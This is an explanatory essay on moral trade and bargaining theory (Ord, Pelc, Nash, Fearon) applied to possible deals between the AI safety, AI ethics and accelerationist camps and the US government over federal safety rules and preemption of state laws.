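# Moral trade between opposing camps in AI safety and governance

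## What moral trade is, and who disagrees about AI

Moral trade is an exchange between people with different moral views that each of them judges an improvement. The philosopher Toby Ord named the idea and gave its standard example in *Moral Trade* (2015). Victoria is a vegetarian because of animal suffering in the meat industry. Paul gives 10 percent of his income to organisations that help the world's poor, does not think animals matter morally, and eats meat mostly because it is convenient. They agree that Victoria will give 1 percent of her income to fight global poverty and Paul will become a vegetarian. They check in with each other once a year, and either can end the arrangement at any time.

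Victoria and Paul make this trade without either changing their mind. Victoria cared somewhat about poverty and used to give about $100 a year to relieve it, but she would never have given 1 percent for that cause alone. In return for the extra money, Paul becomes a vegetarian too, which roughly doubles her effect on animal suffering. Paul would not give up meat for the animals' sake, but he will if his small sacrifice sends several hundred dollars a year to the poor.

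People in AI policy have proposed a similar idea. The policy writer Anton Leicht, in *A Coalition For The Future*, described private conversations at The Curve, a conference in Berkeley in autumn 2025 that brought together people who fear advanced AI and people who want it sooner. Much of the talk was about a "grand bargain" in which the faster-progress side would accept federal safety rules for the most capable AI models in return for a federal law overriding the state AI laws it detests. Leicht thought most of the people he spoke to would have taken the deal, but he also found that they deeply distrusted one another.

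### What counts as moral trade

Ord defines moral trade as "trade that is made possible by differences in the parties' moral views". He calls it pure when both parties see the result as morally better, as Victoria and Paul do. If Victoria paid a stranger to stop eating meat, the trade would be mixed, since she would gain by her own moral views and the stranger would gain money. Deals over AI will often be mixed, because some of the parties want to protect revenue or win elections.

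Moral trade is easy to confuse with an alliance, in which the parties want the same thing on an issue and neither has to give anything up. Ord gives the example of a utilitarian and a Hindu who campaign together for vegetarianism, each for their own reasons. In AI politics, the nationalist broadcaster Steve Bannon and the left-wing senators Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren were allies in this sense, and conceded nothing to each other. Justen recounts in *A guide to the AI tribes* that all three opposed a 2025 proposal to penalise states that regulate AI, and the Senate rejected it by 99 votes to 1.

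Moral trade also differs from persuasion. If Victoria had convinced Paul that animals matter, he would have given up meat without needing anything in return. Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill make this distinction in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay on how humanity might reach a very good future. People might converge on the right moral view and act on it, or only some might, with trade and compromise making up the difference. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the second route is more likely. Trade requires less of people than conversion does, since they can keep their views.

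Ord does not count ordinary trade as moral trade, though it can also do moral good. Suppose the directors of two charities swap a car for a website redesign. Both may think the world is better for it, and they may hold different moral views, but the swap works because one charity needed a car and the other a website. A safety laboratory that lent computing time to a civil-rights group in return for legal advice would likewise be engaging in ordinary trade, even if the two disagreed widely on ethics.

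The political scientist Krzysztof Pelc, in *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?*, thinks Ord's definition does not clearly separate moral trade from ordinary trade. He adds the criterion that each side in a moral trade would prefer the other to share its values. In ordinary trade, someone who likes blueberries benefits from having a neighbour who prefers raspberries, because they can swap. If both wanted the same berries, each would get fewer of them. But Victoria would prefer that Paul cared about animals, because their trade only partly makes up for the difference in their values.

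In Pelc's example of an exchange that fails this test, a Jewish employee works at Christmas and a Christian colleague works on Shabbat, so that each can keep their own holy days. Both honour a serious obligation, but neither wants the other to adopt their observances, and each is better off because the other's calendar is different. Pelc therefore classes the swap as conventional trade. Ord's wording seems to count it as moral trade, because the difference in religious duty makes the exchange possible and he explicitly allows for duties that concern only one's own conduct, such as a duty to tell the truth that doesn't extend to other people's lies.

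For most disputes about AI, the two tests give the same answer. Someone who thinks AI could kill everyone wants other people to take the danger seriously too, and a campaigner against biased policing software wants more than to avoid using it herself. The exceptions are matters of personal conscience. If an engineer hands a weapons project to a willing colleague and takes over work that the colleague objects to, the exchange is much closer to the shift swap.

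### The four parties

Any sorting of people by their views on AI is rough. Kate Gage's *The AI Factions* (2026) counts six factions in American politics alone. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) objects even to the familiar split between "ethics" and "safety", partly because using "safety" to refer only to extinction implies that a biased police algorithm isn't a safety issue for the people it affects. Four broad groups are still enough to show where bargaining is possible.

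The safety camp prioritises preventing catastrophe from advanced AI, including human extinction. Many of its members are longtermists, who consider the effects of our actions on the far future a leading moral priority. The camp mainly wants binding rules on the developers of the most capable models. Justen, who works at a journalism centre that the camp's main funder supports, traces the camp to the online forum LessWrong, where the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky was the central figure, and to effective altruism, a movement for using evidence to do the most good. That funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has directed more than $530 million to the cause since 2016. The camp is divided over Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. People close to Yudkowsky tend to think it hypocritical for building what it warns about, while people close to Coefficient Giving tend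 to regard it as a cautious developer that can set standards for the rest. According to Gage, Anthropic also gave $40 million to the nonprofit behind Public First, a network that backed candidates of both parties in the November 2026 US elections. Members of the camp also disagree, less visibly, about what should happen if catastrophe is avoided. One contributor to the *Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, an online exchange of April 2026, contrasts people who want the future to remain recognisably human with people who would welcome a "worthy successor". In *The flood*, Leicht complains that the camp's representation in Washington consists of a handful of advocacy organisations with a narrow idea of tactics.

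The ethics camp gives priority to harms AI does now, such as discrimination, surveillance and loss of work. It wants developers to answer for what their systems do to people, especially disadvantaged people. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), a survey of research in both fields, lists algorithmic bias and fairness among the camp's main subjects, along with topics that safety researchers mostly don't study, such as the management of workers by algorithm. Justen names Timnit Gebru, whom Google fired in 2020, as a leading figure, and the AI Now Institute and the FAccT conference on fairness, accountability and transparency as the main institutions. The camp's standing complaint about the safety camp is that speculation about extinction draws money, talent and attention away from people AI is already hurting. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics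 Research* (2025) calls this the distraction argument. Justen thinks the original research community has merged into a wider left-leaning opposition to AI, which also objects to its use of water, energy and copyrighted work. In Gage's account, the ethics faction has influence but spent nothing on the 2026 elections, while a separate group of "AI populists", with money from teachers' unions, technology workers and Democratic donors, set out to defeat candidates friendly to the industry. A promise made by a research institute as part of a moral trade would not bind these populists.

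Accelerationists think faster AI development does great good, and they oppose most rules that would slow it because they believe delay leads to deaths that AI could have prevented. They also want preemption, meaning a federal law that stops US states from making or enforcing their own AI laws. Their best-known advocates include the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and David Sacks, who was President Trump's AI adviser in 2025. Their main election group is Leading the Future, a super PAC, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on US elections so long as it does not coordinate with candidates. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that it launched with more than $100 million from backers including Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Gage records that it lost all three of the competitive general-election races it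 picked in November 2026. Some accelerationists want the leading companies to build the most powerful systems they can. Others care most about open-source models and small firms, and suspect that safety rules would protect established companies. *AI discourse analyzed*, which groups about 740 Twitter accounts by the content of their posts, places the two in separate clusters. Accelerationists also differ in their moral views. The founder of "effective accelerationism", the online movement that gave the camp its name, calls himself a post-humanist and expects intelligence to move beyond biology, but an investor can support acceleration for the sake of growth and cheaper medicine without sharing those beliefs.

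Governments want national security, economic growth and the approval of voters, and they have the power to make law, which the other parties need. In September 2026, the heads of leading AI companies signed an accord with President Trump, who called it "morally binding". Six developers are involved, according to Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*. A month later a new federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force, chaired by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, began a 120-day effort to settle how the government should handle AI. Its first official meeting commissioned a report on AI risk and did not discuss new laws, as Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The government is divided over AI, so anyone who bargains with it has to ask which part can keep its side of the agreement. Justen describes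 a contest within Trump's coalition between the technology investors around Sacks and a populist base that distrusts large technology companies and worries about jobs, children and religion. Washington and the states also disagree. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. State officials have kept acting on their own, and in October 2026 eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI over alleged harms to minors. Nearly everyone wants to stay ahead of China, but Justen finds people citing that goal to argue both for strict limits on chip exports and for selling chips freely.

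### Disagreements about facts and about values

These parties disagree partly about what will happen. Bristow and colleagues regard the likelihood of AI that humans cannot control as one of the root differences between the safety and ethics camps. In their account, safety researchers generally think such systems will eventually be possible if development continues, while ethics researchers put the chance in the foreseeable future at negligible or nil. This estimate affects how urgent each camp considers the problem, where it thinks research money should go, and whether it believes the other camp is arguing in good faith.

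The camps also differ in their values. Bristow and colleagues find mainly utilitarian values in safety research, which aims to protect the greatest number of people, including future generations. Ethics research puts more weight on equality and on the people who carry the heaviest burdens. Two people could agree on the probability of a catastrophe in 2040 and still disagree about whether to spend the next million dollars on preventing it or on helping tenants whom a screening algorithm has wrongly rejected.

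Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, tried to measure how much of the argument is of each kind. They took guests' remarks about AI risk from 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast and used several language models to break each argument into its premises. The models then paired optimists with pessimists on the same topic and identified the premises at the root of each pair's disagreement. On existential risk, 40 percent of the root disagreements were about cause and effect, 26 percent were forecasts, and only 11 percent were about values. The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both treat human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether capabilities will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep up and whether a serious failure could be put right. On jobs, forecasts made up almost half of the root disagreements.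 Values made up a larger share in the debate over AI companions, about a third, although that sample was too small to show that they were over-represented.

These figures fit the dispute between the safety camp and accelerationists better than the one between the safety and ethics camps. The method compares people who are hopeful or fearful about the same risk. It cannot measure disagreement over which risk deserves attention first, which is much of the ethics camp's objection to the safety camp. The podcast's guests also lean towards science and technology, so they do not represent well the people who would have to make a deal.

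The kind of trade available depends on how much of a disagreement is about facts and how much is about values. If an accelerationist and a safety advocate want the same future and differ only in their forecasts, a deal between them is ordinary trade by Ord's definition, much like the sale of a share between two investors who disagree about its prospects. Both can still gain by their own estimates. But forecasts change as evidence comes in, and a concession that looked minor when catastrophe seemed remote may look very different two years later. Such evidence is less likely to change differences in values. Koçak and colleagues expect research to narrow disputes over forecasts and causes, and think disputes over values call for translation, reframing or negotiation. They also warn that positions which now rest on forecasts could harden into conflicts of identity, which evidence would do much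 less to settle.

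## How a deal can leave both sides better off

Whether two parties disagree about facts or about values, they will make a deal only if each prefers it to what would happen otherwise. Ord represents this with a simple model from economics. The model lists everything the two parties could do, separately or together, and gives each option two scores, one for how good it is by the first party's moral view and one for how good it is by the second's. It also marks the default, which is what will happen if they make no deal.

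Victoria and Paul, the vegetarian and the donor to the poor, have four options. Ord puts no numbers on their case, but these invented scores would fit it:

| What happens | Victoria's score | Paul's score |
|---|---|---|
| No deal (the default) | 0 | 0 |
| Only Victoria changes, and gives more to the poor | −1 | +3 |
| Only Paul changes, and gives up meat | +5 | −1 |
| Both change | +4 | +2 |

Victoria would most like Paul to give up meat while she keeps her money, and Paul would most like Victoria to give up her money while he keeps eating meat. Neither can get this by agreement, because the other would be worse off than under the default and can refuse. Only the last row is better than the default for both of them.

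Economists call an option Pareto optimal if no other option is better for one party without being worse for the other. Every row except the default is Pareto optimal, including the two that one party would refuse. So a deal must also be better than the default for each person whose consent it needs.

Within a column, a higher number means a better outcome by that person's view, but the zero point and the size of the unit are arbitrary, so Victoria's +4 and Paul's +2 do not mean that she gains twice as much as he does. In this model, the parties' views need not conflict. Options that score well for one party will tend to score well for the other if they largely agree, and badly if they are opposed. Trade requires only that at least one option score higher than the default in both columns.

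### Lotteries and side payments

Sometimes no single option leaves both sides better off. In another of Ord's examples, two people plan to spend Sunday afternoon on separate projects, each chosen for moral reasons. They would get much more done together, but each thinks the other's project is so much less valuable that joining it would be slightly worse than working alone. Suppose working alone scores 10 for each of them, and joint work scores 18 for the person whose project it is and 8 for the other. Each will turn down the other's invitation.

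If the same choice comes up every week, they can take turns, and each averages 13. If it comes up only once, they can toss a coin and both work on the winner's project. Each then has an even chance of 18 or 8, which again averages 13, more than the default of 10. With these numbers, any lottery that gives her project between a 20 and an 80 percent chance is better than the default for both, provided they judge a gamble by its average result.

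A side payment can do better still. Suppose they work on his project, and in return he moves some of this year's charitable giving to a charity she prefers. If the switch is 2 points worse by his view and 5 points better by hers, she ends up with 13 points and he ends up with 16. She does as well as she would with the coin, he does better, and neither has to gamble. Side payments beat lotteries in the same way in the case Ord draws.

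Politicians use both turn-taking and side payments, though rarely lotteries. Ord's example is an independent senator who holds the balance of power and supports several government bills in return for the one policy she cares about most. This is a form of logrolling, the exchange of votes on different bills. A vote on a single bill is all or nothing, but a side that gives way on one bill can be compensated with support on another.

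### When the default is a fight

In these examples, people who fail to agree carry on as before. In politics, the alternative to a deal is often a contest that one side will win. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) imagines two movements racing to control the first artificial general intelligence, an AI so capable that the winner can impose its values on the whole future. The deep ecologists want to preserve natural ecosystems as they are, including the suffering of the animals in them. The animal welfarists want to end that suffering, even if that means eliminating most wild habitats.

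Each side scores victory at 100 and defeat at 0. They are evenly matched, so the race is worth an expected 50 to each. In Tomasik's compromise, the welfarists eliminate 60 percent of the suffering wild animals, choosing those the ecologists would miss least, such as insects that no large animal depends on. They keep some of every species and add robot animals and simulated wildlife that do not suffer. The ecologists might think this about 60 percent as good as total victory. Each side would then get 60 for certain instead of an even chance of 100 or 0.

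The figure of 60 is illustrative, but the reason for the gain is general. The ecologists value some animals more than others, so the welfarists can get most of what they want by removing the animals the ecologists value least. If the ecologists valued every animal equally, removing 60 percent of them would leave the ecologists with a score of 40. The two scores would then add up to 100, as they do on average in the race, so there would be no gain from trade.

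*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) proves a related theorem about two parties in symmetrical positions who bargain over a single issue. If they realize that the issue has several dimensions, and they weigh those dimensions differently, both can expect to do better. Suppose two groups split a budget equally, so each gets half of what it wants. They then notice that the budget has two parts. One group cares four times as much about the first part as about the second, and the other group has the opposite priorities. If each takes the part it prefers, each gets 80 percent of what it wants. People who argue for or against "AI regulation" as a whole may be missing such gains, because different camps care to different degrees about audits, incident reports and liability for harm.

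### How the parties divide the gains

A graph can show the race with the ecologists' score *x* on one axis and the welfarists' score *y* on the other. The best available deals form a curve, which economists call the frontier. If the two sides wanted exactly opposite things, the frontier would be the straight line *x* + *y* = 100. The average outcome of a fight would also be on that line, at (50, 50) if the odds were even, so no deal could leave both sides better off than fighting.

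When there is room for trade, the frontier bulges outwards. A convenient example is the quarter circle

*x*² + *y*² = 100².

At even odds the default is still (50, 50). A deal that gives both sides the same score has *x* = *y* = 100/√2, or about 71, so each side gains about 21 points by not fighting.

For example, a contest over a single resource produces exactly this curve when each side values an additional amount less the more it already has. Let each side's score be 100 times the square root of its share. A quarter of the resource is then worth 50, and half is worth about 71. A side with half the resource has well over half of what it wants because it has already met its most important needs.

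Now suppose the ecologists have an 80 percent chance of winning, so the default becomes (80, 20). The ecologists will refuse the equal deal at (71, 71), since they can expect 80 from the race. The deals both sides would accept run along the curve from (80, 60), where the welfarists take all the gains, to (98, 20), where the ecologists do.

The best-known way to pick one point from such a range is the Nash bargaining solution, which the mathematician John Nash published in 1950. It selects the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over the default, here (*x* − 80)(*y* − 20). Some points on the curve give:

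| Ecologists' score | Welfarists' score | Ecologists' gain | Welfarists' gain | Product of gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 52.7 | 5 | 32.7 | 163 |
| 88 | 47.5 | 8 | 27.5 | 220 |
| 91 | 41.5 | 11 | 21.5 | 236 |
| 94 | 34.1 | 14 | 14.1 | 198 |
| 97 | 24.3 | 17 | 4.3 | 73 |

The product is highest near (91, 42). If the two sides are dividing a single resource, this point gives the ecologists about 82 percent and the welfarists about 18 percent, which is close to their odds of winning the race.

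Nash showed that multiplying the gains is the only rule that meets four conditions. The rule must never pick a deal when another would help one side without hurting the other. It must treat parties in identical positions alike. Its result must stay the same if the parties remove deals they would not have chosen anyway. And it must not depend on the units in which either party measures its gains, which matters here because moral views have no common unit.

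Other rules give somewhat different answers. If each side had to gain the same number of points, the deal would be about (94, 34), although that rule treats the two sides' points as comparable. If each side had to get the same fraction of its maximum possible gain, the deal would be about (90, 43). The deal also depends on the shape of the frontier. Tomasik uses a curve that bulges less, and with the same odds his Nash solution gives the stronger side 88 and the weaker side 34. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021) concludes that no solution is clearly best, since each fails some condition that seems reasonable. Under Nash's rule, for instance, a party can end up with less after new options appear that all favour it.

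All of these answers leave the stronger side above 80, because it would walk away from anything less. The encyclopedia's term for this is "threat advantage", meaning that the party that would lose less from a breakdown can use the prospect of one to press for better terms. Tomasik openly accepts that compromises necessarily follow power, though he thinks most people's sense of fairness gives everyone an equal say. A deal can therefore benefit both parties and still be unfair. A camp with few votes and little money will get only a small share of what it wants, even from a good bargain.

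Each side's bargaining position depends partly on how much power it expects to have later. Tomasik compares a small but growing movement to a startup that has received a buyout offer. Waiting may leave the founders better or worse off. Groupon, for example, turned down $5.75 billion from Google in 2010, and by 2012 the stock market valued it at less than that. Tomasik doesn't want the movement to reduce wild-animal suffering to settle early on poor terms, because he expects it to grow. If both sides expect to gain power, each may put off a deal that would have suited them both.

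In experiments, people use their bargaining power less than Nash's solution implies. Anbarci and Feltovich (2013), in *How sensitive are bargaining outcomes to changes in disagreement payoffs?*, had pairs of people divide a sum of money, with a different fallback payment for each person if they failed to agree. Under the standard theory, raising someone's fallback by a dollar should raise that person's share by 50 cents, but the actual increase was only about half that.

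*How fully do people exploit their bargaining position?* (Anbarci and Feltovich, 2017) reports a later experiment that found a limit to this restraint. Participants earned their fallback payments by doing a repetitive task, and about a quarter of the time one person's fallback was more than half of the whole sum, so that person would have lost money by splitting equally. When the pairs could also trade offers freely until time ran out, the stronger party used its position about as fully as the theory implies. In the other conditions, participants still tended toward an even split. An 80:20 contest is more like the case in which that tendency disappeared, since an equal deal would leave the stronger side 9 points worse off. However, the participants were individuals dividing cash, and political camps have no sum that they can obviously cut in half.

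### Risk and caution

Tomasik gives two reasons why a deal can be better than a fight. One is that the sides value different things, so a deal can benefit both even if neither minds risk. He imagines a contest between beings that want to fill the universe with happy simulated lives and machines that want to fill it with paperclips. The beings mainly need stars, for energy, and the machines mainly need planets, for metal, so they can trade planets for stars.

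The other reason is risk aversion, which means preferring a sure thing to a gamble with the same average result. A deal works like insurance because it removes the gamble of a fight. Tomasik's clearest example is someone who wants only one immortal copy of herself. Winning the whole universe would hardly be better for her than receiving a tiny part of it, but losing would be a disaster, so she gains a great deal from any compromise that guarantees her the tiny part. Tomasik thinks people who care mainly about the survival of humanity are in a similar position, because keeping the present population alive would take very little of the universe's resources. The argument reverses for a side that values the whole universe more than twice as much as half of it, but he thinks such values are rare.

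Only one side needs to be cautious for this to work. An insurance company does not mind the risk of a single house fire, but the homeowner does, and both benefit from the policy. However, the cautious side may get worse terms because of its caution. Suppose two sides have equal chances of winning all of a resource but negotiate a split instead. One judges a gamble by the average share it would receive, while the other has the square-root scores described above. The cautious side will accept anything over a quarter of the resource, and its rival will insist on at least half. Nash's solution gives the cautious side about 37 percent and its rival 63 percent.

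In *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes*, Roth and Rothblum (1982) discuss when risk aversion puts a bargainer at a disadvantage. Under Nash's solution, it does so when the results of the possible agreements are certain. It need not do so when an agreement is risky and could leave a party worse off than no agreement. In that case, a cautious party may need better terms before it will sign, and can get them. Agreements about AI could well carry this kind of risk. A safety advocate who gives up state laws for a federal rule that might prove ineffective is taking a risk, and could reasonably ask for more in return.

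### Why informed parties still fight

If a deal can nearly always leave both sides better off than a fight, fighting is hard to explain. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) illustrates this puzzle with two states that can either agree on how to split $100 or each pay $20 to go to war, with an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is worth $30 to each on average, which is the $50 expected winnings minus the $20 cost. Any split that gives each state more than $30 therefore leaves both better off than war.

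In general, let *p* be the first state's chance of winning, and let *a* and *b* be the losses that fighting itself would cause the first and second states, as fractions of what is at stake. Both states prefer peace if the first state's share lies between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b*. This range exists because fighting destroys something, and the two sides can divide what they save by avoiding it. The range is wider if the states dislike risk. If both do, they would prefer some deals to war even if fighting caused no losses.

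Each side's hope of gaining from a war is therefore not enough to explain it. Fearon asks what kept the two sides from agreeing beforehand on a deal that both would have preferred. Leaders can be irrational, or can leave other people to bear the losses, but he wants to know whether sensible leaders who weigh those losses could still go to war. He finds two explanations convincing.

One obstacle to a deal is that each side knows more about its own strength and resolve than the other does, and has a reason to lie about them. Two overconfident sides may see no acceptable deal. In principle they could correct this by sharing what they know, but a weak side gains by seeming strong, so neither can trust what the other says. AI politics has the same problem on a smaller scale. An election group knows roughly how much its donors are prepared to spend, and it benefits if its opponents expect more.

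The other explanation is that one side may be unable to make a promise the other can rely on. In the first table above, Victoria scores +4 if both she and Paul keep their agreement, but she would score +5 if he kept his part and she quietly dropped hers. Paul will agree only if he expects her to keep her part. States face this problem because no higher authority can hold them to their agreements. Acemoglu's *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* finds the same problem inside countries, where those who hold political power cannot bind their own future actions because no outside body can force them to comply. For example, a Congress that passes safety rules as part of a bargain can repeal them later.

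Some experimental evidence supports this. The "political Coase theorem" holds that, if nothing hinders bargaining, people will agree on efficient policies however power is distributed among them. *The Political Coase Theorem* reports a laboratory experiment on how far this depends on the ability to make binding promises. Groups with more ways to commit themselves generally reached better joint outcomes, even when only some members had the extra ability.

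Fearon also considers disputes over things that can't be divided, such as which of two princes should take the Spanish throne. He finds this less convincing as an explanation of war because the parties, much like Ord's Sunday workers, can find a way out by taking turns, drawing lots or paying each other. Mafia families have reportedly used lotteries to share out construction contracts. When states don't do such things, Fearon thinks domestic politics is usually the obstacle. Powell (2006) goes further and argues that acceptable deals exist even over things that can't be divided, so the real obstacle is committing to them. In the cases he examines, large and rapid shifts in power can cause bargaining to break down. This is worrying for anyone bargaining over AI, because a company or government that expects to be much more powerful in three years will find it hard to convince others that it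 won't reopen the deal.

### An invented example with three camps

The same model fits the "grand bargain" Leicht described, which would trade federal safety rules for preemption. The scores here are invented. Each camp compares a law with a default in which Congress passes neither safety rules nor preemption.

| | Safety camp | Accelerationists | Ethics camp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal safety rules | +10 | −3 | +1 |
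| Preemption | −4 | +8 | −6 |
| Both together | +6 | +5 | −5 |

Accelerationists would oppose a bill with only the safety rules, and the safety camp would oppose a bill with only preemption. If each camp can block the other's bill, neither passes. If both pass, the safety camp gets +6 and accelerationists get +5. As with Victoria and Paul, the deal works because each camp values what it gets more than it minds what it gives up.

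Small changes in the assumptions can undo the deal. If accelerationists think they have an even chance of winning preemption without conceding anything, their default is worth +4 instead of 0, and a package worth +5 gains them only 1 point. They will refuse if they put that chance above 62.5 percent. The safety camp will refuse if it sees more than a 60 percent chance of getting the federal rules without conceding preemption. The table also assumes that each law is worth the same with or without the other. That may be wrong, since the stronger the federal rules were, the less losing state laws would matter to the safety camp.

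The ethics camp loses 5 points. It gains a little from the federal rules, but in this example it depends on state laws for protection against the harms it cares about most. The package is therefore a Pareto improvement for the two camps that negotiate it, but not for all three. The row adds up to +6, but the camps' points have no common unit, so the total does not show that the gains outweigh the loss.

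Ord acknowledges that a moral trade can make things worse by the moral views of people outside it. He doubts that such losses would outweigh the benefits if people of all views traded often enough, since many trades would also help outsiders. His argument is weaker when some groups are better placed to trade than others. In Holcombe's account of public policy, members of an elite who can negotiate easily bargain with one another, often leaving everyone else worse off. An extra clause protecting some state laws might make up for the ethics camp's loss. But if the other two camps can pass the package without its support, they have no reason, judging by their own scores, to add one.

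## What each camp could concede at low cost

The best concessions for a camp to offer are those it minds least and the other side wants most. Real negotiators have no table that scores each concession, so they have to work out which ones these are.

### Comparative advantage

Pelc illustrates this with a vegetarian and a man who believes it is wrong to use proprietary software. She doesn't much care which software she uses, and he doesn't much care what he eats, so she gives up proprietary software for a year and he gives up meat. Pelc calls a cause that someone cares about intensely, to the exclusion of others, a "pet issue". The trade is possible because each person is indifferent to the other's pet issue.

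Pelc compares this to comparative advantage, the economic principle that countries gain by specialising in the goods they can produce while giving up the least of other goods. In moral trade, each person produces a change in their own behaviour. Changing software is a small sacrifice for the vegetarian, as changing diet is for the software advocate.

Whether a trade benefits both sides depends on the rate at which each would exchange one thing for the other. Suppose a woman would go without proprietary software for up to five years if a man gave up meat for one year, and he would agree if she went without the software for at least three months. Any period between three months and five years would then benefit both, and neither needs to know who feels more strongly.

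The rates change as people trade more. The vegetarian may not miss her photo editor, but she would find it harder to give up the program she needs for work. In Pelc's model, further trades are worthwhile until the two rates are equal.

People who share a value can also trade if they weigh it differently. In 1987 the charity Conservation International bought $650,000 of Bolivia's debt at a discount, and Bolivia in return set up protected areas in the Amazon. Bolivia may well have valued the forest too, but it was poorer and had more urgent uses for money. More than 140 such swaps have followed. Most people in AI politics likewise want AI to be both safe and useful, but differ over how much of one they would give up for the other.

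### What the parties ask for and refuse

Published positions give a first idea of what each camp would trade. On the safety side, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) issued a blueprint for federal law in August. ARI wants minimum standards for developers' safety plans, independent checks that developers meet those standards, and more government insight into how companies build their most capable models.

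In September, ARI (2026) joined the Future of Life Institute, Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and others in a letter to Senate leaders. The signatories asked for binding government standards and compulsory independent audits, and urged Congress not to replace strong state laws with weaker federal ones. They called these demands a minimum, and said that further rules on children's chatbots deserved attention but were not part of that minimum. A group that worries mainly about catastrophe could probably give up those extra rules with little loss, but Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group that also signed, might not be able to.

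The safety camp might also accept weaker rules for products already on sale. In a 2026 interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast, Leicht argued that the most frightening scenarios involve models that companies use only internally, which might be stolen or escape the company's control. Restrictions on public release do little to prevent either, and may lead companies to keep more of their work internal. The camp is less flexible about overriding state laws. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called one bill the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it overrode state laws so broadly.

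Andreessen's venture capital firm, a16z, speaks for many accelerationists. In *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*, the firm calls for a federal framework that protects individuals and families as well as innovation and competition. In *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, it favours laws against harm to consumers and opposes new laws that only regulate how developers build models. The tech policy coalition Chamber of Progress went further after the November elections and asked the new Congress to set AI safety standards, according to Dille's (2026) *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*.

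Moderate accelerationists may have more to offer. In *Failing the Future*, Leicht tells them to support a law that pro-technology politicians could defend to worried voters in 2028. He expects such a law to include at least help for workers and some third-party oversight. He admits that Leading the Future, the accelerationists' main election group, would reject this.

The ethics camp's clearest recent demands come from campaigners, who are closer to Gage's "AI populists" than to the researchers. In *Bleeding the Future*, its campaign against Leading the Future, QuitGPT accuses the group of promoting mass surveillance, replacing workers and giving AI companies legal immunity. Leicht's interview suggests what such campaigners could concede. He thinks people who worry about jobs mainly object to AI being everywhere, and would not much mind if companies kept developing better models in private.

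The US government is firmest on China. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that President Trump has resisted slowing AI down because he fears China would gain an advantage. His administration objects much less to safety checks. According to Leicht, it accepted the release of Anthropic's Fable model once it believed the company's filters would block dangerous requests.

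| Party | Wants most | Could concede cheaply | Will not concede |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety camp | Binding federal standards and independent audits (ARI) | Extra rules on children's chatbots (ARI); some rules on released products (ChinaTalk) | Strong state laws in return for weaker federal ones (ARI, Bullock) |
| Accelerationists | One federal law that overrides state laws (Gage) | Consumer protection (a16z); for moderates, help for workers and outside oversight (Leicht) | Laws aimed only at how developers build models (a16z) |
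| Ethics camp and allied campaigners | Limits on surveillance and the replacement of workers (QuitGPT) | Restrictions on development inside companies (ChinaTalk) | Legal immunity for AI companies (QuitGPT) |
| US government | A lead over China (Fortune) | Safety checks before release (ChinaTalk) | A general slowdown (Fortune) |

The "cheap" column is the least certain, because it relies partly on an outside analyst's judgement of what people would accept. Still, it suggests a trade that few people discuss. Accelerationists could accept strict rules on how companies and police use AI. In return, campaigners against present harms could stay out of the fight over how developers build it, which would lose the safety camp a potential ally.

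The safety camp can compete for the same support by backing rules on how AI is used, which it has little reason to oppose. Consumer groups have already signed a letter that puts the safety camp's main demands first. A direct deal between the safety camp and accelerationists is harder, because each most wants what the other is least willing to give. The outside oversight that Leicht recommends is one of the few points on which they overlap.

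Stated positions are also partly opening offers. Fearon's account of bargaining implies that a party that admits it would give up little by making a concession can expect little in return. Where a party puts its effort may be better evidence of what it values than the positions it states. For example, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed a regulatory framework proposed by OpenAI and found that the company had specified preemption far more fully than the tests, thresholds and assessors that the safety rules would depend on.

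### When every issue becomes the same issue

Pelc thinks political polarisation destroys many opportunities for moral trade. An American conservative could once care intensely about economic freedom and have moderate views on social questions. As people's opinions on religion, climate and vaccines line up with their party, fewer people are indifferent to anything the other side cares about. Pelc calls this "dimensional collapse". The vegetarian can offer to change her software only because that choice doesn't yet show which side she is on.

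In the earlier example of two groups sharing a two-part budget, the gains from trade disappear as each group's preference for one part weakens. Each group puts a weight of *w* on the part it prefers and 1 − *w* on the other, so if each takes its preferred part, it gets a fraction *w* of what it wants. That is 80 percent when *w* is 0.8 and 60 percent when *w* is 0.6. When *w* is 0.5, neither group prefers either part, and the trade gives them no more than an even split would.

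American voters' views on AI do not divide strictly along party lines. In Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 74 percent of Democrats and 61 percent of Republicans wanted more regulation. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* describes an early 2026 survey that asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled each of eight issues better than Trump. On AI regulation, 73 percent of Democrats and 8 percent of Republicans thought she would. That 65-point gap was large, but it was the smallest of the eight.

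Differences in how voters rank their aims leave room for trade. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September poll in which similar shares of Democrats and Republicans gave high priority to human control of AI, protecting workers and innovation. Democrats cared more about environmental harm, and Republicans more about competing with other countries. A Democrat might therefore accept more public support for AI companies that compete with China in return for limits on pollution from data centres.

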